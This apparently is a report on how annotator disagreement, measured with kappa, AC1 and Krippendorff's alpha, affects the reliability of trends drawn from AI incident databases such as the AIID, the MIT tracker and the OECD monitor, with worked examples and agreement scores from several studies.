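# Annotator disagreement and the reliability of trends in AI harm data

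## What trends are drawn from AI harm labels, and who assigns the labels?

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which, according to press reports or other public documents, an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The entries range from robotaxi collisions to wrongful arrests after a false face match and telephone scams with cloned voices. The people who run these databases, or language models working for them, label each entry by kind of harm, cause and severity. Anyone can then count the dated, labelled entries by year and plot a trend, and these trends reach policymakers and the press. Booth (2026) wrote in the Time magazine article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of malicious uses of AI had grown eightfold since 2022. That figure came from counting labels that a language model had given to news stories.

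Two careful readers often label the same news story differently, and language models' labels differ from people's and from each other's. If the labels are unreliable, the trends drawn from them may be too, though working out how much takes some analysis.

In this report, an *annotator* is the person or language model that assigns a label. A *label* is the category or score assigned, such as "privacy harm" or "severity 4". A *taxonomy* is a fixed set of defined categories that the annotator must choose from, and a *severity scale* is a set of categories ordered from slight to grave. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm, though each database defines the term differently.

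### From a court filing to a point on a chart

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained legal errors generated by an AI tool. The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists the event as Incident 1558.

An editor first had to decide that the case was an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The harm need only be alleged because the database records public claims and does not judge whether each one is true. Under the guide, editors check whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped bring about the event, whether someone suffered or narrowly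 escaped harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. The errors in this case became an incident when the motion was filed with the court. If a colleague had caught them in a private draft, the editors would normally have treated them as a product error or as an "issue", their word for a hazard without a harmful event.

The editor then checks whether the database already holds the event, because a second article, a sanction or an apology belongs in the existing entry. The editor next assigns a date. Atherton and McGregor prefer the day of the harmful event and use a news story's publication date only as a last resort, so Incident 1558 has the filing date. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) shows that the incident was added to the database between May and July, but it appears under April on a monthly chart.

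The event then needs a category. Atherton placed it in a group of 19 entries about failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records. A separate project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to relabel the whole database with different categories, and this case is hard to classify under them. One annotator might choose misinformation, because the text was false, while another might choose system failures and limitations, because the tool was not up to the job. The cause could be the AI that produced the errors or the lawyers who filed them. The burden on the court and the other parties doesn't fit neatly into any of the tracker's kinds of harm. The annotator's choice of category determines which count for 2026 rises by one.

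### Who does the labelling

The AIID's editors write the titles and descriptions and tag the companies and systems involved. Harm labels come from taxonomies that other groups apply to the entries. One of these groups is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET recognises an AI harm only when an entity experiences harm or potential harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. It separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify (such as an injury or financial loss), from intangible harm, such as bias or a privacy violation. It considers data on tangible harm more consistent.

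Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Colleagues review the annotations, and a random selection goes through a further quality check before publication. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels from CSET's taxonomy at the time.

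The MIT tracker aims to cover every incident, about 1,600 so far, and can do so because a language model reads them instead of people. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two calls per incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns one of seven risk domains, a narrower subdomain and a cause. The cause has three parts: whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. In the second call, the model rates severity separately for ten kinds of harm. Five are broadly material: injury to people, lost money, and damage to the environment, to property and to infrastructure. The other five are breaches of privacy, unequal treatment of groups, toxic or malicious content, harm to civil and human rights,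 and harm to democratic norms.

The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The second call receives only a structured list of the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also assigns one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal). The model writes a short justification for each decision so that readers can trace mistakes. Mylius asked readers to treat the resulting trends as illustrative. The scheme, or at least its description, has changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, mentions thirteen categories of harm beside its timeline chart and ten in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

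The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses language models even to choose the entries in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor starts from a news service that groups articles about the same happening into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (which have led to actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model uses three articles to write the summary and assign harm type and severity, and finally checks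 whether the event duplicates an older one.

The OECD adopted this procedure in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and has been relabelling earlier entries to match. By November 2026 its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,900 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the number classified in the MIT tracker. The models' justifications for recent entries also include reasoning about two categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that are not in the published method's three-way scheme.

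A fourth collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also gathers public reports and maintains its own taxonomy of harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reproduces AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An event must therefore become public to count as an incident, and a harm that builds up slowly over years fits the definition poorly.

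Companies that run AI systems have a different source, the conversations themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its case studies on that figure. Unlike a news-based count, the figure can be given as a share of users, because OpenAI knows how many it has. But it still depends on labels, since someone or something had to decide which conversations showed explicit signs, and OpenAI cautions that for such rare events small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. Outsiders cannot check those labels because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they cannot analyse incident records that a developer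 keeps internal.

### Three kinds of trend

The simplest trend is the number of incidents per month or year. This count depends on the label "incident" and on a decision about where one event stops and the next begins. Databases apply the label differently. When a Microsoft service outage took down the assistant Copilot, the OECD monitor's model labelled it an incident, even though the company denied that AI had caused the failure. Atherton and McGregor leave out routine outages unless they do consequential damage, and also require that the AI helped to produce the harm. A near miss counts as an incident in the AIID but only as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The distinction can be hard to apply consistently even within one database. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor carried an entry on a warning from the police commissioner of Hyderabad. Its summary describes AI-assisted attacks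 "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the model labelled it a hazard on the ground that no harm had yet occurred.

A second kind of trend follows one category, either as a number (such as the number of scams) or as a share of all incidents. It depends on every decision behind the total and also on the choice of category. The decision about which incidents to include can also change how the categories compare. CSET's charts give results both for all the AIID incidents its annotators labelled and for the smaller group that meets CSET's own definition of AI harm. Among all the labelled incidents, arts and entertainment is the second most common sector with 35, ahead of transportation with 28. In the smaller group, the incidents keep the same sector labels, but transportation has more incidents than arts and entertainment, 21 to 19.

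The third kind of trend is in severity, meaning whether harms are getting worse or whether more of them pass some threshold. Severity requires the most delicate judgement, and the two experts in a small MIT pilot reached only "fair" agreement on it. The trend also depends heavily on how the scale treats near misses. In *CSETv0*, an older set of CSET labels in the AI Incident Database, "severe" covers cases where a small number of people died or were gravely injured and also cases where they almost were, so the number of severe incidents can rise without any additional deaths. A chart in the MIT tracker uses the highest of each incident's ten ratings across categories of harm. One overestimate in any category may be enough to raise an incident's position on the chart, while an underestimate lowers it only if it affects the category that should have been rated highest.

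### Ambiguity that editing does not remove

Paeth and colleagues, who include long-standing editors of the AIID, conclude that better definitions will not eventually settle disagreements over labels. They reviewed difficult entries and two taxonomies in use. The review shows where the difficulty comes from but does not provide error rates.

AI harms can be hard to label partly because their timing and extent are unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process or when the harm ended, and the episode could be counted as one incident or as one per family. Other harms are spread so thinly across a society that no single victim can be identified, as when a recommendation system allegedly directed election-fraud videos to the viewers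 most inclined to believe them.

Repeated entries make the count ambiguous. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the rise from nearly tenfold to threefold, and the remaining cases are too few to be strong evidence of a trend.

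The remaining difficulty is that some labels depend on facts nobody has. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues note that this may be impossible to determine. Companies may not have logged what their systems did, or may have lost the logs, so mandatory reporting would not supply all the missing facts. In the older CSET set of 100 incidents, annotators marked 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Severity is also hard to label, because annotators cannot grade a loss whose size no one reported.

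CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and questions to help its annotators agree more often. Paeth and colleagues say this reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the same report. Another taxonomy on the AIID lets annotators mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". This reflects their uncertainty better than a forced choice would, but anyone charting the data must still decide whether to count the potential causes.

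### Media attention and wider use

Labels are only one reason a trend line may mislead. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw incident count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use AI (the *exposure*), and how often harm occurs per use. Only a rise in the last would mean that the systems have become more dangerous.

Atherton told Time that the rise in the AIID's numbers partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD says that incidents in its own monitor seem to get more press attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The counts also depend on where editors look. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, Atherton grouped 25 under political influence operations, and 14 of those concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. Atherton found them by searching Kosovo's local press and working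 backwards. Five of the 14 are dated 2025, so the search also raised the count for a year that had already ended. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Accounting for exposure can reverse a trend. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025 among users in the United States. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of conversations with bad responses grew by two thirds, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates rely on one company's figures, which the researchers extend to all chatbots, and they rate their confidence as medium.

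Dividing by exposure does not correct wrong labels, however. The 4 million are conversations that someone classed as bad responses under a particular standard, and a stricter standard in the second year would have produced a different rate from the same conversations. Mengesha and colleagues expect stable biases to cancel when an analyst compares two periods, assuming the measurement method stays the same.

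## How is agreement between annotators measured?

A labelling method can stay stable between two periods only if its results are repeatable. Researchers test repeatability by having two or more annotators label the same incidents separately and comparing the labels. The simplest summary is *raw agreement*, the share of incidents to which two annotators give the same label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports it as the "exact match percentage".

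Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even when annotators label incidents at random. Suppose two people each pick 10 of 100 incidents at random and call them "severe" and the rest "not severe". On average, both will call 81 incidents "not severe" (90% of 90%) and 1 incident "severe" (10% of 10%), so they will agree on 82 incidents without having read any of the reports. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a medical example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases even though their ratings are unrelated.

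The number of categories also affects how often annotators agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people choosing at random between equally likely categories agree half the time when there are two categories, but only a third of the time when there are three. The MIT tracker sorts incidents into 7 risk domains and 24 subdomains, so 60% raw agreement would be more impressive for the subdomains than for the domains.

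### Kappa, and two tables with the same raw agreement

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a score that allows for chance. *Kappa* is the agreement that two annotators achieve beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement for one category is the share of incidents that one annotator puts in it multiplied by the share that the other does. The total chance agreement is the sum of these products across all categories. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing at the same rates, and negative when they agree less often than that.

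Two sets of labels can have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. In the table below, annotators A and B label 100 incidents, few of them severe, and another 100, about half of them severe.

| | Both say severe | Only A says severe | Only B says severe | Neither says severe | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe is rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
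| Half are severe | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

When severe incidents are rare, at 10% of each annotator's labels, chance agreement is (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.82. The annotators agreed on 90% of incidents, which is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44. When half the incidents are severe, chance agreement is 0.50. The same 90% agreement is then 40 points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.80. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* starts from the same evenly split table and shows that kappa falls as the split becomes more uneven, with raw agreement held at 90%.

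When both annotators call the same number of incidents severe, kappa equals the share of A's severe incidents that B also calls severe, minus the share of A's other incidents that B calls severe. In the rare case, B calls 5 of A's 10 severe incidents severe (50%) and 5 of the other 90 (5.6%), so kappa is 0.44. In the evenly split case, the shares are 90% and 10%, so kappa is 0.80. Artstein and Poesio use the same algebra to show that, for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other confirms. The 85 incidents that neither annotator calls severe raise raw agreement but barely affect kappa.

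### Is a low score for a rare category a paradox?

In two 1990 papers, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it as a paradox that high raw agreement can go with low kappa. Annotators who agree on nine cases in ten seem to be doing well, but their kappa can be only 0.44 if what they are looking for is rare. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example with 125 people. One rater finds a trait in 123 of them and the other in 120, and they agree on 118 people, or 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative, at −0.03.

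Gwet blames the way these scores estimate chance agreement. Kappa's formula compares the annotators with people who guess every time, but real annotators may guess only when they don't know the answer. Gwet assumes that two annotators agree half the time when at least one of them guesses, so chance agreement is half the proportion of cases that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that proportion, so Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of cases that the annotators put in the category. This approximation treats a more even split as a sign of more guessing. Chance agreement becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), and Gwet puts this into kappa's formula to get a coefficient called AC1. When severe incidents are rare, with *p* at 0.10 and observed agreement at 0.90, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.88.

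Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that two unrelated annotators with the same rates will *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as a category becomes rarer, even though agreement by luck is then most likely. They illustrate this with two raters who each put 90% of cases in one category and disagree as much as those totals allow. The equivalent for severity would be A and B each calling 10 of 100 incidents severe with none in common, which would still give an AC1 of 0.76.

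| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are severe, 45 of 50 shared | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe is rare, 5 of 10 shared | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Severe is rare, none of 10 shared | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Vach and Gerke have the better argument for anyone charting severe incidents, because such a chart contains only the incidents labelled severe, and in the bottom row the annotators agree on none of them. Gwet's own example has the same weakness. One rater found the trait absent in two people, and the other found it absent in five other people. Artstein and Poesio also defend the low scores, arguing that when one category is very common, indiscriminate labelling produces high agreement, so the test of reliability is whether annotators agree on the rare category.

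Gwet is right, however, that kappas are hard to compare. If annotators make mistakes at fixed rates, kappa falls towards 0 as the category becomes rarer. A database with rarer severe incidents may therefore have a lower kappa than another, even if its annotators are just as good. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative labels. In the rare case, the annotators gave 20 "severe" labels between them and 10 of these matched, so agreement on "severe" is 50%. Agreement on "not severe" is 170 out of 180, or 94%. These figures don't correct for chance, but they show which label the annotators agree on less.

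Readers also need to check which coefficient a study reports. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports agreement of 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1 for the same set of diagnoses by one pair of clinicians. On a verbal scale designed for kappa, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial".

Kappa also hardly distinguishes scattered disagreement, which may leave a total unchanged, from a consistent difference in strictness, which changes it. This limitation matters more for trends. In the original example, A and B disagreed about which incidents were severe, but both counted 10. Suppose instead that A calls 15 incidents severe and B calls only 5 of those 15 severe. A's chart would then show three times as many severe incidents as B's. Raw agreement is still 90%, and kappa is 0.46, slightly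 higher than in the original example. Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed this effect and counted it as a second paradox. Judging a count therefore requires each annotator's totals as well as kappa.

### Ordered scales and more than two annotators

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point severity scale, a 1 against a 2 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. In 1968 Cohen introduced *weighted kappa*, which assigns a penalty to each pair of labels:

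weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The MIT pilot used the common quadratic version of weighted kappa, in which the penalty is the square of the distance between the labels. A one-step difference has a penalty of 1 and a three-step difference has a penalty of 9. Suppose two annotators sort 100 incidents into slight, moderate and severe, each using the labels 40, 40 and 20 times, and disagree on 30 incidents. Ordinary kappa is 0.53 regardless of how far apart their labels are. Weighted kappa is 0.73 if all 30 disagreements are one step apart, but only 0.20 if 20 of them are between slight and severe.

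The right penalties for disagreement depend on how people will use the labels. If one annotator rates an incident 3 and another rates it 4, the choice between those ratings hardly changes the year's average severity. But it determines whether a chart of incidents rated 4 or higher includes the incident, so agreement about that threshold needs a separate check.

*Krippendorff's alpha*, developed by Klaus Krippendorff for the analysis of texts and media, works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Its formula uses disagreement:

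alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels that annotators gave to the same incident. Expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of incident. The analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two labels. For unordered categories, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, while for numbers it is the squared distance between them. The calculation leaves out incidents with only one label because there is no other label to compare it with.

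The choice of scale can change the result noticeably. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

With two annotators and unordered categories, alpha is usually close to kappa. It is 0.45 for the table in which severe incidents are rare, and it is the same when A calls 15 incidents severe and B calls 5, because alpha calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels rather than from how often each annotator uses each label. Artstein and Poesio prefer this approach for testing a labelling procedure, since a reliable procedure should give the same results whoever applies it.

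### Ten incidents or 150

All these scores are estimated from a sample, which may be small. The MIT pilot had ten incidents, and its researchers note that reclassifying one shifts raw agreement by ten percentage points. If two annotators agree on 9 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement on incidents in general is about 60% to 98% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). If they agree on 135 of 150, it is about 84% to 94%.

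Kappa is even less certain when the category is rare. If two annotators each call a tenth of incidents severe, each will use the label once, on average, in a sample of ten. When each uses it exactly once, kappa has only two possible values: 1 if they pick the same incident and −0.11 if they pick different ones. There may also be no incidents in the sample that either annotator called severe. In the rare case above, 15 incidents in 100 got a severe label from at least one annotator, so about a fifth of random samples of ten would include none of them. Raw agreement would then be 100%, and kappa would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

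With 150 incidents in the same proportions, the usual large-sample formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 around a kappa of 0.44. For the evenly split labels, the interval around 0.80 is about 0.7 to 0.9. A sample large enough to estimate kappa for a common category may therefore be too small for a rare one.

Simulations by Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal*, found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases to be usable, depending on the length of the scale. A precise estimate needs more. Showing that agreement is significantly better than chance is also not enough. Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers should want to know how far annotators fall short of perfect agreement, and that a confidence interval is more useful for this than a significance test.

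Collecting several ratings for each incident helps less than one might expect, because a reviewer who misreads a report may get several of its ratings wrong at once. The pilot's severity score, for example, is based on 100 pairs of ratings, ten for each of ten incidents.

The selection of incidents also affects the score. The pilot included at least one incident from each of the seven risk domains. Similarly, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to balance a test set across labels so that a few common ones do not dominate. This is a good way to find weak categories, but annotators will usually get a higher kappa for a given category on a balanced sample than on the full database, where the category may be rare.

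### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

Annotators must work separately for their individual agreement to be measured. Artstein and Poesio say that if annotators discuss their labels or settle them by majority vote, the results cannot show whether other people would reproduce them. The MIT pilot's two reviewers first labelled the incidents separately, which allowed the researchers to measure their agreement. The reviewers then discussed their differences and produced a *consensus label* for each rating.

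Agreement with a consensus label tends to be higher than agreement between the people who produced it. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's label twice. Each reviewer then agrees with the consensus on eight incidents. A model that agrees with the consensus on seven would exceed the reviewers' agreement with each other, but it would match the consensus less often than either reviewer. The MIT pilot compared its models' agreement with the consensus against the agreement between its two reviewers, so a model could pass that test while matching the consensus less often than a reviewer did.

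*Consistency* is how often one annotator gives the same label when shown the same incident again. The MIT researchers ran each model three times on every incident. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, but it assigned the EU AI Act's risk levels poorly until the researchers clarified its instructions. High consistency doesn't require skill, since a model that labelled every incident "minimal risk" would score 100%.

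*Accuracy* is agreement with the correct label, and two annotators can agree perfectly while both are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents caused severe harm, but the press reports for 10 of these don't mention the injuries. Two careful annotators read the reports, and both label only the other 10 incidents severe. Their raw agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the severe incidents. Discussion wouldn't correct these mistakes, and a third annotator with the same reports would probably repeat them. Shared assumptions can also lead annotators to agree on a wrong label. A model that disagrees with a consensus label may therefore be right, and Fang and colleagues warn that even carefully prepared reference labels may contain errors.

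The rate of disagreement sets an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy. If every incident has one correct label and two annotators differ on 10 of 100 incidents, at least one of them is wrong about each of those 10. That makes at least 10 errors in 200 labels, so their average accuracy cannot be above 95%. It could be much lower, because incidents that both annotators mislabel in the same way do not count as disagreements.

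Even a correct accuracy figure can be misleading in the same way as raw agreement. If 10 of 100 incidents are severe, an annotator who never uses the label "severe" is 90% accurate but reports no severe incidents. Working out how labelling errors affect a count requires both the share of severe incidents that the annotator misses and the share of other incidents that the annotator wrongly labels severe.

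## How often do people agree when they classify AI incidents?

People who classify AI incidents independently tend to agree on what happened, but they agree less on the type of harm or its cause, and least on its severity. The evidence comes from a handful of small studies, with agreement scores that range from barely above chance to almost perfect. Much of this variation seems to depend on what the annotators were asked.

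### Severity and risk level

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of the labels in its incident tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports of ten incidents and filled in a survey, using the same criteria and instructions as the tracker's language model. They could use only the evidence in the reports, not outside information or prior knowledge of a case. The sample had one incident from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains: discrimination and toxicity; malicious actors; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

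The reviewers applied all of the tracker's schemes, two of which are ordered scales. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity, which each reviewer rated for ten kinds of harm per incident, and 0.56 for the four risk levels of the EU AI Act. The Initiative describes these scores as "fair" and "moderate" agreement, respectively.

A weighted kappa of 0.31 means that the reviewers' average penalty for disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. The size of the gap between their ratings depends on how they used the scale. If both had spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average squared gap would be 4 by chance and about 2.8 at a kappa of 0.31, a typical difference of 1.7 points. Their ratings were probably more bunched, which would make the gaps smaller.

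Pooling the ten kinds of harm should have made agreement easier, because most incidents involve only a few of them. Two reviewers will readily agree, for example, that a chatbot's invented legal citations did negligible damage to the environment. Such easy ratings raise kappa when pooled with higher ratings for other kinds of harm, so kappa for the harms that an incident did cause could be lower than 0.31.

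Neither score is precise, because both come from the same ten stories and the same two people. The pilot is reasonable evidence that experts can disagree substantially about severity, but not that they agree more about EU risk levels.

Raters agreed even less about severity in a study of hypothetical harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people foresee harms from the AI applications they are building. Its 42 participants, all employees of one large technology company, listed possible harms from applications such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 989 harms. Three raters per harm used a four-point scale to say how far they agreed that it was likely to occur and that it would severely affect the person or group concerned. The average weighted kappa between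 pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

One harm was that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. Its three raters scored its severity 1, 3 and 4, and its likelihood 1, 4 and 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave high scores may have known something about how journalists use such tools. The sample may also partly explain the low kappas. While using the tools, participants kept only harms they would report to colleagues, which probably removed many of the trivial ones. If most of the remaining harms were similarly severe, raters had few clear differences to agree on.

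### Whether an incident belongs in a count

To count one type of incident, annotators only have to decide whether each case fits a description. Mengesha and colleagues write the description as a question with a subject and a risk event. In their question about self-driving vehicles, for example, the subject is a vehicle at automation levels 3 to 5, and the risk event is an injury or property damage. An incident is counted only if it matches both.

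The researchers tested this on two questions, one about injuries from self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots. They had a language model sort incidents into full matches, partial matches and non-matches, and drew a random sample from each group. Three people judged the vehicle incidents and four judged the chatbot incidents, without seeing which group each incident came from. These judges marked the subject and the risk event as true, false or indeterminate.

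People agreed well on the risk event, with a mean kappa of 0.80 for vehicles and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on the subject, with 0.67 for vehicles and 0.51 for chatbots. The difference may come from facts missing from the reports. A short account of a crash often doesn't include the vehicle's automation level, and level 2 driver-assistance systems fall outside the question. An account of a chatbot conversation may not include the user's country.

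An incident is counted only if it matches on both subject and event. Mean kappa for that combined decision was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. The vehicle score is lower than the separate scores for subject and event because a disagreement about either can change the result. The chatbot score is higher than the score for subject alone. One likely reason is that "false" and "indeterminate" both keep an incident out of the count, so two people who differ only over those answers agree on the result.

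These scores probably overstate how well people would agree across a whole database. The sample deliberately included matches, near matches and non-matches, but real matches are rare. In the AI Incident Database, the researchers' program found only 14 full matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025. Kappa would be lower for such a rare category, even if annotators made errors at the same rates. The means also come from just three pairs of people for vehicles and six for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. Their annotators also recorded severity and the number of people harmed, but the published agreement scores cover only the matching decisions.

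### Kind of harm and cause

The largest sample comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Each incident received one category for harm to the individual child, one for harm to society and one "failure mode", meaning the most direct way the system or its use went wrong. The team tested its definitions on some of the incidents, and two members then labelled the rest independently. The researchers measured agreement on a random 150 incidents before discussing their disagreements.

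Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. If the 150 incidents had the same mix of categories as the full dataset, these scores correspond to raw agreement of about 80% and 73%. The two coders would then have chosen different failure modes for about 40 of the 150 incidents.

Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff's convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so they treat every finding about failure modes as provisional. The score of 0.67 is at the bottom of the tentative range, and the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.76 around it.

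The coders disagreed most where two failure modes overlap. They had trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules or regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and this was recorded as a violation of contextual norms. Amazon kept children's voice recordings after their parents had asked for deletion, which was an example of a failure to comply. A careful reader could class the Snap case as a failure to comply too.

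The confused categories include the three most common failure modes: violations of contextual norms (398 incidents), malicious use (228) and non-compliance (227). Their exact order is therefore uncertain. But each confused pair falls within one broader family, so these disagreements don't change the family totals. Violations of contextual norms and non-compliance are both deployment failures (779 incidents), and improper and malicious use are both misuse (297). The study's finding that deployment failures far outnumber technical failures of the model (196) is therefore more reliable than any ranking of individual failure modes.

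Engineers at Microsoft agreed much more closely about causes, though they were classifying a different kind of incident. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious failures in a service that runs language models for customers. The four possible causes were infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. Two raters tested draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers then divided the incidents among themselves. A second round of labels for 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

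The paper also gives raw agreement of about 90%, which doesn't quite fit its kappa. About 60% of the incidents were inference engine failures. With that mix, two disagreements in 31 incidents would give a kappa of 0.89 and raw agreement of 94%, while three would give about 0.83 and 90%. The discrepancy is one incident, and agreement was high either way.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors. It reports a kappa of 0.79 for agreement between two language models on whether the disclosed passages described the harm. The study's human checks compared one person with a language model, so they don't show how often two people would agree either.

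### The scores side by side

The table orders the human scores from lowest to highest.

| What people had to decide | Study | People and items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an imagined harm | Wang and colleagues | 3 of 7 raters per harm, 989 harms | Weighted kappa 0.09 |
| Likelihood of an imagined harm | Wang and colleagues | Same | Weighted kappa 0.14 |
| Severity of a reported harm | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2 reviewers, 10 ratings for each of 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
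| Whether a chatbot incident has the right subject | Mengesha and colleagues | 4 raters | Mean kappa 0.51 |
| EU AI Act risk level | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2 reviewers, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Whether a vehicle incident fits the whole question | Mengesha and colleagues | 3 raters | Mean kappa 0.56 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Jiao and colleagues | 2 coders, 150 incidents | Kappa 0.58 |
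| Failure mode | Jiao and colleagues | Same | Alpha 0.67 |
| Whether a vehicle incident has the right subject | Mengesha and colleagues | 3 raters | Mean kappa 0.67 |
| Whether a chatbot incident fits the whole question | Mengesha and colleagues | 4 raters | Mean kappa 0.68 |
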